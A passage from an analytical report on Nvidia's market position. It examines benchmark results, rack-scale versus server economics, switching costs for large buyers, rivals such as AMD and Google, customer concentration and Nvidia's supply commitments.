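| 32 GPUs in four servers | 2.6 ms | 10.0 ms | 12.6 ms |
| 32 GPUs in one rack | 2.6 ms | 1.4 ms | 4.0 ms |

Four servers joined by the slower network are no faster than one server, because communication takes up the time they save on memory. The same 32 chips in a single rack take a third as long. Doubling the GPU's arithmetic speed, with the same memory and links, wouldn't change any number in the table.

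### What MLPerf and InferenceX measure

MLPerf is a family of tests from MLCommons, an industry consortium. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a target accuracy, according to Koparkar's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (2026), a post on Nvidia's blog. Other MLPerf tests cover inference. In the June 2026 training round, 24 organizations submitted 95 results, according to 快科技's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report. Vendors and cloud firms submit their own systems, tune them for the tests and choose which ones to run. MLPerf is therefore a good guide to how systems perform when experts run them, but its times don't reflect price.

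SemiAnalysis runs the InferenceX benchmark, which began in October 2025 as InferenceMAX. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) wrote in *InferenceMAX* that the benchmark runs continuously because hardware improves sharply about once a year, while software improves daily. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) report in *InferenceX v2* that a full run uses close to 1,000 GPUs. For each system, they plot output per GPU against interactivity, the tokens per second each user receives. An operator can serve many users slowly at low cost or a few users quickly at higher cost, so a single score would hide most of what a buyer needs to know.

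SemiAnalysis then divides its estimate of the cost of owning each machine by the machine's output to get a cost per million tokens. Nvidia and AMD both supply hardware and engineers, so each company's machines run near their best. Earlier tests used random text and a single exchange, while a newer one, AgentX, replays recorded sessions of AI agents writing code, which have much longer inputs.

### Separating the chip, the rack and the software

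Comparing Blackwell with Blackwell Ultra best isolates the chip's contribution, because both come in 72-GPU racks with the same generation of NVLink. According to 快科技, Blackwell Ultra trained models up to 1.6 times as fast at equal scale, thanks to faster 4-bit arithmetic, more memory and a higher power limit. Part of the gain therefore came from using more electricity.

Rubin has different chips and links from Blackwell Ultra but the same number of GPUs in a rack. Nvidia (2026) reports that in the November 2026 training round, 1,024 Rubin GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes, while the same number of Blackwell Ultras took 8.03 minutes. On the other six tests, which used between 64 and 128 GPUs, Rubin was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. In September's inference round, Rubin was 95 per cent faster than Blackwell Ultra, according to *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a report by the Hungarian hardware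 site HardverFokusz.hu.

These gains look smaller after accounting for price. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, estimate that a Rubin GPU costs its owner $3.57 an hour, 51 per cent more than a Blackwell Ultra at $2.36. At those rates, training DeepSeek-V3 on Rubin would be about a quarter cheaper. On the other six tests, the extra speed roughly matches the extra cost. Nvidia expects software to improve Rubin's times, as it did with Blackwell. In November, however, a buyer training models like those in the six tests had little financial reason to prefer the new rack, unless power or time was short.

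Patel and colleagues isolated the effect of the rack by comparing Blackwell GPUs in eight-GPU servers with Blackwell GPUs in an NVL72, both running DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model of the same design as DeepSeek-V3. At 60 tokens a second per user, each GPU in the rack produced slightly less than three times as many tokens as one in a server. At 130, the advantage almost disappeared, and the rack cost more per token. An operator answers each user faster by serving fewer users at once, so the system handles less data at a time and eight GPUs are enough.

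Later InferenceX results show the same limit on newer models. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares systems running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens a second per user. The Blackwell rack cost $5.92 per million tokens, 175 per cent more than a Blackwell server. The Blackwell Ultra rack cost $2.10, about the same as the Blackwell server. The cheapest Nvidia system was an eight-GPU Blackwell Ultra server at $1.41. On agentic work with another model, MiniMax M3, SemiAnalysis found that ordinary servers beat both racks because Dynamo, Nvidia's software for directing requests to GPUs, had become the bottleneck. Nvidia can probably fix that, but a vendor that designs the whole system together can still have a weak part.

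Software accounts for a large part of the gains. Patel and colleagues found that output per GPU on Blackwell servers doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026, with no change in the hardware. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Nvidia's software raised performance by as much as 1.6-fold between one MLPerf inference round and the next. That maximum matches the typical training gain from a new generation of chips.

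Software also affects how good new hardware looks. In February 2026 Blackwell Ultra was only 1.1 times as fast as Blackwell in 4-bit inference of DeepSeek-R1. It later delivered 2.31 times as much output per dollar on the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro at mid-range speeds, because its extra memory allowed a layout that did not fit on Blackwell, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research*. The best result from software came from outside Nvidia. TileRT, an open-source engine, reached up to 500 tokens a second per user on a single Blackwell server, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. That is about three times as fast as a Blackwell Ultra rack with the usual engines.

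Nvidia and its partners advertise much larger gains. At Rubin's launch, Nvidia said that Rubin would train mixture-of-experts models with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell. Rubin's twofold MLPerf gain over Blackwell Ultra, multiplied by Ultra's best gain over Blackwell, gives at most a 3.2-fold gain over Blackwell. For inference, CoreWeave published a tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt over Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues showed that this figure depends on using Blackwell with 2025 software as the baseline. Against Blackwell Ultra with July 2026 software, CoreWeave's Rubin results were nearly twice as good up to 100 tokens a second per user and about four times as good at 200. CoreWeave took those measurements on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them.

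The claims are even larger for agents. Koparkar reports more than ten times the throughput per watt on MLPerf's new agentic test, and Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports up to 30 times on AgentX, a result SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed when Nvidia published it. Long agent sessions do benefit from Rubin's larger and faster memory, but "up to 30 times" describes the most favourable point on a curve. Ibarra and colleagues found Rubin 5.4 times ahead at 300 tokens a second per user, mainly because Blackwell Ultra could barely run at that speed. That advantage doesn't justify a higher price for buyers who don't need such speeds.

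### When a free chip is too expensive

Huang argued at Stanford in 2024 that Nvidia's systems cost so much less to operate that competitors' chips would not be cheap enough even if they were free. This can be true at a data centre that has run out of power.

Suppose a site can draw a fixed number of megawatts. Filled with the weaker system, it earns R a year after running costs. Filled with the better one, which does r times as much work per watt, it earns r times R. The better hardware costs H a year and the weaker hardware is free. The better system wins only if rR − H is more than R, which is the same as

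(r − 1)R > H.

R has to exceed H if the better system does twice as much work, and 5H if it does only 1.2 times as much. Huang's claim therefore depends on how far ahead Nvidia is and how much a site earns relative to its hardware cost.

Patel and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of the second quantity. A cloud firm selling access to DeepSeek-R1 could make a gross margin of up to 83 per cent on input tokens and 45 per cent on output, after hardware depreciation. Revenue would then be about six times cost on input and 1.8 times on output. If R were twice H, free chips would be the worse choice once r passed 1.5, and if R were six times H, the threshold would be about 1.17. Those margins assume full use, and a site that is idle half the time earns half as much.

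Rivals charge for their chips, and the same reasoning shows how much a power limit hurts them. A rival with Nvidia's production costs can charge as little as 0.25H, so it can compete only while (r − 1)R is less than 0.75H. If R is three times H, the rival can compete only if Nvidia's lead is below 1.25. Where power is plentiful, the same rival can compete against a lead of nearly four.

SiliconANGLE applies similar reasoning to networks. In its example, raising the utilization of a $50 billion site by 10 per cent is worth $5 billion, so a better network effectively costs nothing. The $5 billion is correct as a saving on construction, since the owner gets the output of a site a tenth larger. But it is a one-time saving, and SiliconANGLE treats it as income.

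The calculation assumes that power is the scarce resource. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) compares the tokens people used in mid-2024, about 125 per person a day, with the 44,500 that US AI electricity could have produced, and concludes that the limit then was the deployment of hardware. The comparison covers whole countries, though, and a particular site can run short of power when the grid as a whole does not. But an owner who has power and can't get Nvidia systems is better off with almost any chip than with an empty hall. R is also unlikely to stay constant. If every data centre doubles its output, the price of tokens will fall, and the better system will earn less than r times R.

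### Integration, modularity and bundling

*The Innovator's Solution* (2003), by Clayton Christensen and Michael Raynor, argues that integrated products win while even the best product falls short of what customers need. The parts then depend on one another in ways that standards don't capture, so a firm that designs all of them can get more performance. Once products are good enough, customers care more about price, speed of delivery and choice, and modular products win because standard interfaces let different firms improve each part separately. Profit then moves to whichever part still isn't good enough.

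AI accelerators mostly fit the first stage, because developers still want more than any system can deliver. But what counts as good enough depends on the job. A buyer whose job fits in eight GPUs can't use everything the 72-GPU rack offers, and so has good reason to compare suppliers.

Rivals are writing the standards that a modular market would need. AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others started UALink in 2024 as an open alternative to NVLink, and its first specification, published in April 2025, supports up to 1,024 accelerators. Two months later, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium published its own specification, which adapts ordinary Ethernet for traffic between racks. Neither standard will be useful until vendors sell fast, reliable switches that follow it. AMD's 72-GPU rack, which carries UALink traffic over Ethernet, will be an early large-scale test.

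Nvidia has opened its own designs in part. Its Spectrum-X networks use standard Ethernet protocols and can run several network operating systems. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's AI networking moat is real* (2026) grants that this openness is real, but argues that openness has to be judged across the whole system, where the integration that gives Nvidia its lead also makes customers dependent on it. Inside the rack, Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion in May 2025, which lets other firms connect their own CPUs or accelerators to NVLink. In December 2025, Amazon said its Trainium4 chip would support it. Buyers can then choose their processor, but Nvidia still controls the link and sells the equipment around it. In Christensen's terms this is a sensible hedge, because if accelerators become interchangeable, Nvidia would still own a part of the system that isn't.

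Bundling can look much like integration to a customer, but it ties products together through contract terms, a discount or a better place in the queue, rather than by making them work better together. It can therefore sell a mediocre product on the strength of a good one. There is a strong case that NVLink is integration, because InferenceX shows a nearly threefold gain from it on some workloads. That case would be harder to make for the links between racks, since network cards and switches from other firms can do the same job.

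In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Justice had sent subpoenas in an inquiry into whether Nvidia makes it harder to change suppliers and penalizes buyers who don't use its chips exclusively. Nvidia denied receiving a subpoena, and the department had filed no case by the end of 2025. Reuters reported that the European Commission sent questionnaires in December 2024 asking whether Nvidia ties its GPUs to its networking products. The Commission had opened no formal proceedings a year later.

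China has gone furthest in acting against Nvidia. Its market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking firm Mellanox in 2020 on several conditions, including that Nvidia not force Chinese customers to buy the two companies' products together. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the antimonopoly law and said it would investigate further. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, which makes the finding weaker evidence of bundling.

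An order against tying would remove some pressure on customers but would not change the NVL72's performance. Only an order to open NVLink itself would affect the advantage described in premise 2.

### Whether rivals can copy co-design

Patel and colleagues noted in February 2026 that Google and Amazon already had rack-scale systems in service. Those systems have an advantage in latency, which Ibarra and colleagues put at several times higher on Blackwell's NVLink than on the links in Google's and Amazon's chips. In *MLPerf Training v6.1*, Schilling (2026) reports that Google also kept pace with Nvidia in the November training round, although only Nvidia's platform had results on all seven tests.

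A counterargument in Nvidia's favour is that a rack is easier to copy than the software that makes it useful. AMD's experience supports this. Large AI developers combine three techniques when they serve models: 4-bit arithmetic, spreading a model's experts over many GPUs, and using separate GPUs to read prompts and write answers. Patel and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X was competitive with some of these techniques switched on, but far behind Nvidia's Blackwell servers with all three. Modelling by both SemiAnalysis and AMD indicated that the hardware should have gained from the combination, but AMD's software prevented this. Patel and colleagues estimated that AMD was more than six months behind.

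A six-month lead can shrink quickly, though. In the two months before that judgment, AMD nearly doubled its output on DeepSeek-R1 at some speeds. In the September inference round, a cluster of 512 AMD GPUs had the highest output on the same model, though Nvidia's Blackwell entries used only 288. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) claims that the MI355X often matches a Blackwell Ultra rack when both run in the same mode.

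InferenceX cost figures show that Nvidia's advantage depends on the operating point. For the Kimi K2.5 family of models, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts Nvidia's Blackwell rack at $0.039 per million tokens and AMD's MI355X at $0.132 at the cheapest of three operating points. At the most expensive point, AMD is cheaper, at $0.258 against Nvidia's $0.334. The MI355X comes in eight-GPU servers, so this is close to the comparison in premise 2. The premise is right about large models served to many people at moderate speeds, a large part of the market, but wrong about fast responses.

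Co-design does more to improve a system than to keep competitors out. It keeps out firms that make only a chip or only a switch, but it only delays firms that can pay for a whole system. That delay is mostly in software, and Nvidia has to keep renewing it.

### When one part is late

A firm that designs its chips, networks and software as one system needs every part ready at the same time. If each of six chips had an independent 95 per cent chance of being ready on time, the chance of all six being ready would be only 74 per cent. The rack adds further risks. Ibarra and colleagues report that Blackwell's copper backplane had many reliability problems when production began, and the reported Kyber delay also concerns the board at the centre of the rack.

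Nvidia limits the damage by changing less than its language suggests. Rubin kept Blackwell's rack format, and Ibarra and colleagues expect production to start much faster because Nvidia has already solved the backplane's problems and removed the cables from the compute trays. Nvidia also offers Rubin on an eight-GPU board for servers with ordinary x86 processors, so a late rack needn't stop all sales of the chip. In March 2026 it added a seventh chip, the Groq 3, to a platform it had presented two months earlier as having six. Parts that can be added or dropped like that are separable, which helps Nvidia's schedule but somewhat weakens its explanation of why nobody else can do the same.

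Software is coupled to the hardware in the same way. Rubin can run the low-level routines that engineers wrote for Blackwell, so customers could start quickly and tune later. Blackwell couldn't run Hopper's routines, so engineers had to rewrite them from scratch. Ibarra and colleagues expect the move to Feynman in 2028 to require a similar rewrite, so customers would have to do some of the same work they would need to do to leave Nvidia.

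## What it costs a large buyer to change suppliers

Premise 3 is that leaving Nvidia costs large buyers more than a rival can offer them. The best-known cost is rewriting software, but a move also affects staff, buildings and, if the buyer is a cloud company, its own customers. Some costs are much the same for a buyer of any size, while others rise with every chip bought, so the premise may hold for some costs but not others.

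### Switching costs, network effects and plain preference

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces switching costs to a customer's investment in its current seller that "must be duplicated for any new seller". Months spent tuning code for one maker's chips are such an investment. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, write that a buyer faces switching costs when it wants its own purchases, this year's and next year's, to work together, and network effects when it wants compatibility with other users, for example to use the same software.

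CUDA creates both switching costs and a network effect. A company with a million lines of CUDA code has a switching cost. A company with no code may still choose Nvidia because of the network effect, since tutorials and open-source programs are written for CUDA and job applicants know it. ARPU's *The Wrong Nvidia Moat*, a newsletter essay from April 2026, quotes Huang arguing that developers want above all to write for a large installed base.

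A buyer may also stay without being locked in, because Nvidia's system suits its work best. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice-president, made this case to the Chinese business outlet Yicai in March, saying that a chip built for a single model would be efficient but that nobody could improve how the model ran on it afterwards. Repeat orders don't show why a buyer stays, but one that stays by preference will leave as soon as a rival offers something better.

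In the economists' models, sellers compete hard for early customers if they expect to lock them in, then charge them more later. Nvidia's history fits this loosely. From 2006 it built CUDA into its gaming cards and gave the software away, so a student could learn it on a card costing a few hundred dollars. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used two such cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom.

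Klemperer also describes a "fat-cat" effect. A seller that has many locked-in customers and charges old and new customers the same price does best by keeping that price high. A cheaper entrant can then win new customers, and the leader's share tends to shrink. Switching costs could therefore protect Nvidia's margin better than its share. Klemperer says they obstruct large-scale entry most when the market is growing slowly, because an entrant then has to win over other firms' customers. With spending on accelerators doubling in a year, a rival can grow substantially on new work alone. Klemperer admits that there was little convincing evidence from real markets that switching costs raise profits.

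### Where software is tied to one vendor

Most AI developers work in PyTorch, a free framework, and never write instructions for the chip itself. A line or two of PyTorch code can call for a whole layer of a model, and several levels of software turn that code into work for the chip. At the lowest level are kernels, small programs that thousands of the chip's units run at once on different data.

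| Layer | What it does | On another maker's chip |
|---|---|---|
| Model code in PyTorch | Describes the model as a series of operations | Mostly runs unchanged |
| Compilers such as Triton and XLA | Turn operations into instructions for a particular chip | Work if someone has adapted them to that chip |
| CUDA libraries such as cuDNN and NCCL | Supply fast versions of common operations and move data between GPUs | The other maker supplies its own versions |
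| Hand-written CUDA kernels | Run one operation as fast as possible | Need translating and tuning |
| PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language | Gives close control of the chip | Needs rewriting from scratch |

Code near the top of the table moves easily but may run slowly. One example is attention, the operation in which a model compares each token with the others. "FlashAttention-3", a 2024 paper, reported that the previous version of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, reached about 35 per cent of an H100's peak speed. A new version written for Hopper chips such as the H100 reached up to 75 per cent. PyTorch can compute attention on a rival's chip without FlashAttention, but if it runs half as fast, the chip in effect costs twice as much. Most of the software cost of switching is therefore the cost of recovering the lost speed.

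ARPU argues that the largest AI developers are the least trapped by CUDA, citing OpenAI, which built Triton, and DeepSeek, which wrote parts of its system in PTX. Triton supports this argument because it now works on AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, so kernels written in it can move between them. But PTX is a lower-level Nvidia language than CUDA, so using it tied those parts of DeepSeek's system more closely to Nvidia.

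Sellers can also deliberately make switching harder. Klemperer's example is Gillette, which kept redesigning its razors so that other firms' blades would not fit. Nvidia's CUDA licence forbids customers from reverse-engineering compiled CUDA programs to run them on other makers' chips. This makes the cheapest way to switch harder for a firm with old programs, but developers can still rewrite their own source code. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer. Developers use Hugging Face's site and libraries to share open models, and the libraries support several makers' chips. If the libraries came to work best on Nvidia's chips, the top layer of the table would become less neutral.

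### Fixed costs and costs that grow with the order

Suppose a buyer plans to spend S on accelerators and a rival offers to do the same work for a fraction s less. Moving involves a one-off cost F, however many chips the buyer uses, and a cost c on every dollar spent. The buyer gains by moving if sS is greater than F + cS, which is the same as

s > F/S + c.

For a buyer that spends $80 billion over four years, a one-off switching cost of $500 million is about 0.6 per cent of spending. For a buyer that spends $80 million, a switching cost of only $2 million is 2.5 per cent. If the large buyer had to pay $500 million every year, because each new generation of chips needs fresh tuning, its total would be $2 billion, also 2.5 per cent. A rival that was 10 per cent cheaper would save it $8 billion before switching costs.

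Fixed costs therefore can't explain why large buyers stay. The reason must be that switching costs grow with the size of the order, that a rival's chips aren't actually cheaper for the buyer's workload, or that the rival can't deliver enough of them.

Rewriting kernels, adopting new tools, retraining and retuning are mostly fixed costs. Retuning matters less because AI developers replace their models often and can shape the next one to a different chip. Feynman will probably require engineers to rewrite their low-level code in 2028, which would reduce the added cost of switching then. If that rewrite would cost a buyer $400 million and rewriting for a rival's chip would cost $500 million, switching would add only $100 million.

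A buyer that changes suppliers may also have to refit its data centres. AMD's eight-GPU servers go into ordinary racks, but its 72-GPU system, Helios, uses a rack twice the usual width, and a hall planned around Nvidia's racks may need new power and cooling connections to house it. The cost rises with the number of halls, though a buyer can avoid most of it by choosing the supplier before it builds. A contract can be a greater obstacle to changing suppliers than the refit. Nvidia has guaranteed part of the payments on a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years and that, with limited exceptions, will host only Nvidia's computing hardware (Nvidia, 2026).

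The loss in resale value from switching grows in proportion to the order. Suppose Nvidia hardware that cost $100 sells for $20 after four years, and a rival's equally priced hardware sells for $5 because fewer people can use it. The buyer of the rival's chips loses an extra $15 on every $100, or $12 billion on an $80 billion order, which is 24 times the cost of rewriting the software. The figures are invented, but they show how a modest cost per chip can outweigh a large fixed one.

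Large buyers can avoid much of this loss by keeping their old chips. Memory speed usually limits inference, so *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) compares chips by the cost of reading a petabyte (a million gigabytes) from memory. It estimates about 17 cents on a new Blackwell Ultra system bought in 2026 and about 5 cents on an H100 whose purchase cost the owner has already written off. An owner therefore has good reason to keep its old Nvidia chips running their existing software while it buys new chips elsewhere. Resale matters more to smaller cloud firms that borrow against their chips.

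For the biggest cloud companies, the main obstacle to changing suppliers is their own customers' attachment to CUDA. A cloud company can move its own work, such as search or its own AI models, to any chip it likes, but not the work of customers who rent Nvidia GPUs to run CUDA programs. According to ARPU, Huang describes a flywheel in which start-ups build on Nvidia because it is everywhere, and cloud companies then have to stock Nvidia to serve them. Even Google, which has the strongest alternative, was among the first to receive Rubin racks.

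Smaller customers seem able to move. 郑 (2026) reports in *没有黄仁勋的英伟达，还能守住芯片霸主地位吗？* that Google says nearly 100 organizations now use its TPUs, including trading firms, retailers and universities. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* names Cirrascale, a cloud provider with 25 data centres, in describing how rivals were winning over customers even before Huang resigned. A count of customers does not show how much work each one moved, and some may have started new projects on TPUs and left everything else where it was.

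### What happened when people moved their code

AMD launched ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, in 2016. ROCm's programming language copies most of CUDA's function names, and AMD supplies a tool that translates CUDA source code automatically. For years the results were poor. SemiAnalysis spent five months in 2024 testing AMD's MI300X, which had better specifications than the H100, and found the public version of AMD's software too buggy to train models without help from AMD's engineers.

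In June 2025 AMD said that version 7 of its ROCm software ran inference on the MI300X about 3.5 times as fast as version 6. If that is right, customers who switched early were getting less than a third of the inference speed the chip could reach. In SemiAnalysis's February 2026 tests, AMD's software for the newer MI355X still lagged behind Nvidia's.

These tests mostly use popular open models, which AMD tunes itself, spreading the cost over all its customers. A developer with a private model of unusual design has to do much of that work itself or persuade AMD to help. The benchmarks therefore show how well a ported model can perform, but not how much it costs to port one.

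Moving from Nvidia to a TPU is a bigger change than moving to AMD, because Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs work in similar ways. Google's compiler, XLA, plans a whole program in advance, and PyTorch code that keeps changing the size of its data can force it to stop and plan again. Google's own engineers mostly use a different framework, JAX. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was working with Meta on TorchTPU, a project meant to let PyTorch users move to TPUs with little extra work. Google presumably started it because PyTorch users were finding the move too hard. A vendor can spend heavily on removing such a barrier, because it does the work once and every customer benefits.

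AI agents can now do part of the porting. In January 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had moved the CUDA part of a program to ROCm in about half an hour. This was one person's account of one program, and translating between two such similar languages was already easier than making the translated code run fast.

Agents can also speed up kernels. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an agent that rewrites programs and tests each version, had sped up a kernel used in training Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent and a version of FlashAttention for GPUs by as much as 32.5 per cent. Kernels suit this method because a computer can check whether a new version gives the right answer and measure how long it takes.

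Cheaper porting matters most to small buyers. If agents cut the $2 million bill to $200,000, it falls from 2.5 per cent of an $80 million budget to 0.25 per cent. The same tenfold cut saves the large buyer about half a percentage point, which would hardly change its decision. But if start-ups can leave CUDA cheaply, cloud companies will have less need to stock Nvidia chips for them, so agents could indirectly make large buyers less dependent on Nvidia. Nvidia's engineers can use agents too, so easier porting need not narrow the difference in speed.

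### AI developers that use several suppliers

Anthropic serves its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In September 2025 it published an account of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse. Two were specific to TPUs. In one, a wrong setting caused Claude to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In the other, a change to the way Claude picks its next word triggered a hidden bug in Google's compiler. Anthropic wrote that the faults were harder to diagnose because they produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms.

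Using several suppliers appears to require continued testing and debugging as well as the initial porting. Anthropic evidently found this worthwhile, as it has since expanded its use of TPUs. Its case may still understate the work others would face, because it designed its software for several kinds of chip and because Google and Amazon are its investors as well as its suppliers. A company with ten years of CUDA code and no such partner would find the move harder.

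Anthropic has also rented more Nvidia capacity. Matsuoka reports that it leases all of Colossus 1, a data centre built by Elon Musk's xAI with more than 200,000 Nvidia GPUs, for about $1.25 billion a month. A developer that can run its models on any accelerator will take whatever is available, so low switching costs can bring it back to Nvidia as well as let it leave.

At an AMD event in October 2024, a Meta executive said that Meta was serving all live traffic for its largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, on AMD's MI300X. A single model that answers huge numbers of requests is the easiest workload to move to a new supplier, because the buyer can write one set of kernels and use it for all of them. Training is harder to move because researchers change the model constantly.

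In February 2026 OpenAI released a small, very fast coding model that runs on Cerebras chips, but said that GPUs remained the most economical choice for general use. OpenAI will also use AMD's Helios racks, as will Meta. But the 20-year leases in Ohio commit OpenAI to Nvidia on a far larger scale than the coding model commits it to Cerebras.

This evidence counts against the idea that moving is too expensive, but it doesn't refute premise 3, because the large independent developers other than Anthropic have added suppliers without moving most of their work. This is what we would expect if they could afford to port their work but Nvidia's systems were still better, or easier to get, for much of it.

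### A few buyers with very large orders

In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia reported that one direct customer accounted for 16 per cent of its revenue. Over the first half of the financial year, three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 per cent. In the year to January 2026, its largest direct customer accounted for 22 per cent, according to *Segment Information* in its last annual report.

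These figures are a poor guide to who uses the chips. A direct customer is whoever buys from Nvidia, which may be a cloud company or a manufacturer that assembles racks for one. Companies disclose customers that account for at least a tenth of revenue, so two of the three had fallen below that level in the July quarter. At least one of those two must have accounted for about a fifth of revenue or more in the previous quarter. Between those two quarters, revenue from customers based in Taiwan, home to many of the assemblers, rose from $12 billion to $27 billion, while revenue from US customers fell slightly. Much the same users were probably getting the chips through different direct customers.

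Nvidia's figure for hyperscalers is more useful. They accounted for 51 per cent of revenue ($48.7 billion) in the July quarter and 52 per cent in the October quarter. ARPU puts the share of the five largest at roughly 60 per cent. If five companies shared October's $60.1 billion equally, each would be spending about $48 billion a year with Nvidia, more than twice as much as the large buyer above. A $500 million porting bill would be about 0.3 per cent of four years' spending at that rate.

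A buyer spending $80 billion can profit from porting its software even if it never changes suppliers. If the threat of leaving wins it a 3 per cent price cut, it saves $2.4 billion, nearly five times the $500 million it spent on the port to make the threat believable. A buyer spending $80 million would save $2.4 million from the same cut, but its port would cost $2 million, so it has little reason to do it. Large buyers also know what a chip should cost, because most of them design their own. ARPU expects "negotiated erosion", in which custom chips that do some work 30 to 40 per cent more cheaply help customers get better terms from Nvidia without displacing it.

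A second supplier also protects a buyer against trouble at the first. *Fallout from the Nvidia scandal may dampen the exuberance around the AI boom* (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026) quotes the finance professor Chester Spatt, who said after Huang's resignation that buyers could become "much more reluctant to concentrate their purchases with a single source". Nvidia has not yet reported a full quarter since then, so it is unclear whether orders have changed. But a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year with one supplier already had reason to want another before November.

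Nvidia can respond by selling more to customers without these options. On the August earnings call, Kress said there was a huge market outside the hyperscalers of buyers with no interest in custom chips, such as governments, newer cloud firms and ordinary companies. Porting costs are the biggest obstacle for these buyers, who already account for Nvidia's fastest growth. Farrell and Klemperer's analysis suggests that a seller negotiating with each customer can give discounts to those able to leave and charge the rest more. Nvidia's overall margin could then stay high while its largest customers paid less, and outsiders couldn't tell because Nvidia doesn't publish margins by customer.

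The newer cloud firms are less captive than Kress's description suggests, since some rent their capacity to AI developers that can use several makers' chips. Even the largest buyer gains little bargaining power by threatening to leave when demand is high enough for Nvidia to sell that buyer's systems to someone else.

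## Scarce supply and financed customers as other explanations

Premise 4 is that Nvidia's releases, co-design and customers' switching costs would still protect it if supply were plentiful. That has not yet been tested. Nvidia (2025) quoted Huang as saying that "cloud GPUs are sold out", and a year later the company was still signing contracts to secure parts. Its success could therefore also be explained by its holding more of the scarce inputs than its rivals do, or by its financing some of the demand for its own products.

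### Three inputs that limit production

An accelerator needs processor dies, memory and a base that joins them.

The dies come from leading-edge wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC prints its finest circuits. Each Rubin uses two dies, both nearly as large as a printing machine can expose. A wafer has room for about sixty of these dies, enough for at most about thirty Rubins, and defects reduce that number. Phone and computer makers also want capacity on the same production lines.

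High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips with connections running vertically through the silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all of it, and each Rubin needs eight stacks. HBM uses roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so producing more of it leaves less wafer area for PC and phone memory.

Advanced packaging joins the dies to the memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), mounts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries much denser wiring than a circuit board could.

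The scarcest input limits how many accelerators the industry can make. If a year's wafers are enough for 10 million accelerators, packaging for 8 million and memory for 7 million, the industry can make only 7 million, and a new packaging line does not raise output until there is more memory.

Akimitsu gives packaging a concentration index (HHI) of 8,100 and HBM 4,174, equivalent to markets of 1.2 and 2.4 equal-sized firms. Akimitsu also argues that a price rise upstream barely changes the cost of the finished product, because each input is a small part of it, and that the real danger is losing the input altogether. Memory is an exception, since Matsuoka puts it at 40 to 50 per cent of the cost of an accelerator's parts. If memory is 45 per cent of what Nvidia's systems cost to make, a 31 per cent rise in memory prices would account for the whole fall in gross margin that Nvidia expects.

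The shortage may last for years. Matsuoka expects new memory factories to make a real difference only in 2027 and 2028, and reports that SK Hynix's leaders have warned the shortage could continue until 2030. Micron expects tight supply beyond 2027, according to Visible Alpha (2026), a market-data service. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) lists special glass cloth, chip substrates and many-layered circuit boards alongside HBM as parts in short supply. So even if Huang is right that no single bottleneck lasts more than two or three years, the shortage as a whole could last much longer.

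### What Nvidia has promised to pay

Nvidia's supply commitments were $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to a summary of *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*. They reached $119 billion in April 2026, $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Revenue doubled over that year, while the commitments rose nearly eightfold.

The figure covers components and factory capacity. Most of the increase up to July came from long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원* (정, 2026). Nvidia has also made commitments to customers and to fund its own research. Its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* lists them as of 26 July, along with a large guarantee it signed in August.

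| Commitment | $ billion | What Nvidia has agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and capacity | 279 | Buy components, mainly memory, and factory capacity |
| Cloud services | 29 | Rent computing for its own research |
| Leases for its own use | 25 | Occupy data centres for up to 20 years |
| Equity investments | 25 | Buy stakes in AI developers and other private companies |
| Capital expenditure | 8 | Buy equipment and property |
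| AI cloud agreements | 36 | Support smaller cloud firms by buying capacity they can't sell |
| Leases for others | 20 | Sign leases that it expects to hand over to third parties |
| Guarantees | 108.5 | Cover partners' site costs if they default |

These add up to about $530 billion, the total 卜 also reported in *英伟达表外承诺飙升至5300亿美元*. For October, Shilov gives $540 billion in commitments to suppliers and customers, but this probably excludes the guarantees, which July's $530 billion includes. Without them, July's total was $422 billion, and adding the $111 billion rise in supply commitments gives $533 billion, close to Shilov's figure. With the guarantees, the October total would be nearer $650 billion.

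### Reserved capacity as a barrier and a risk

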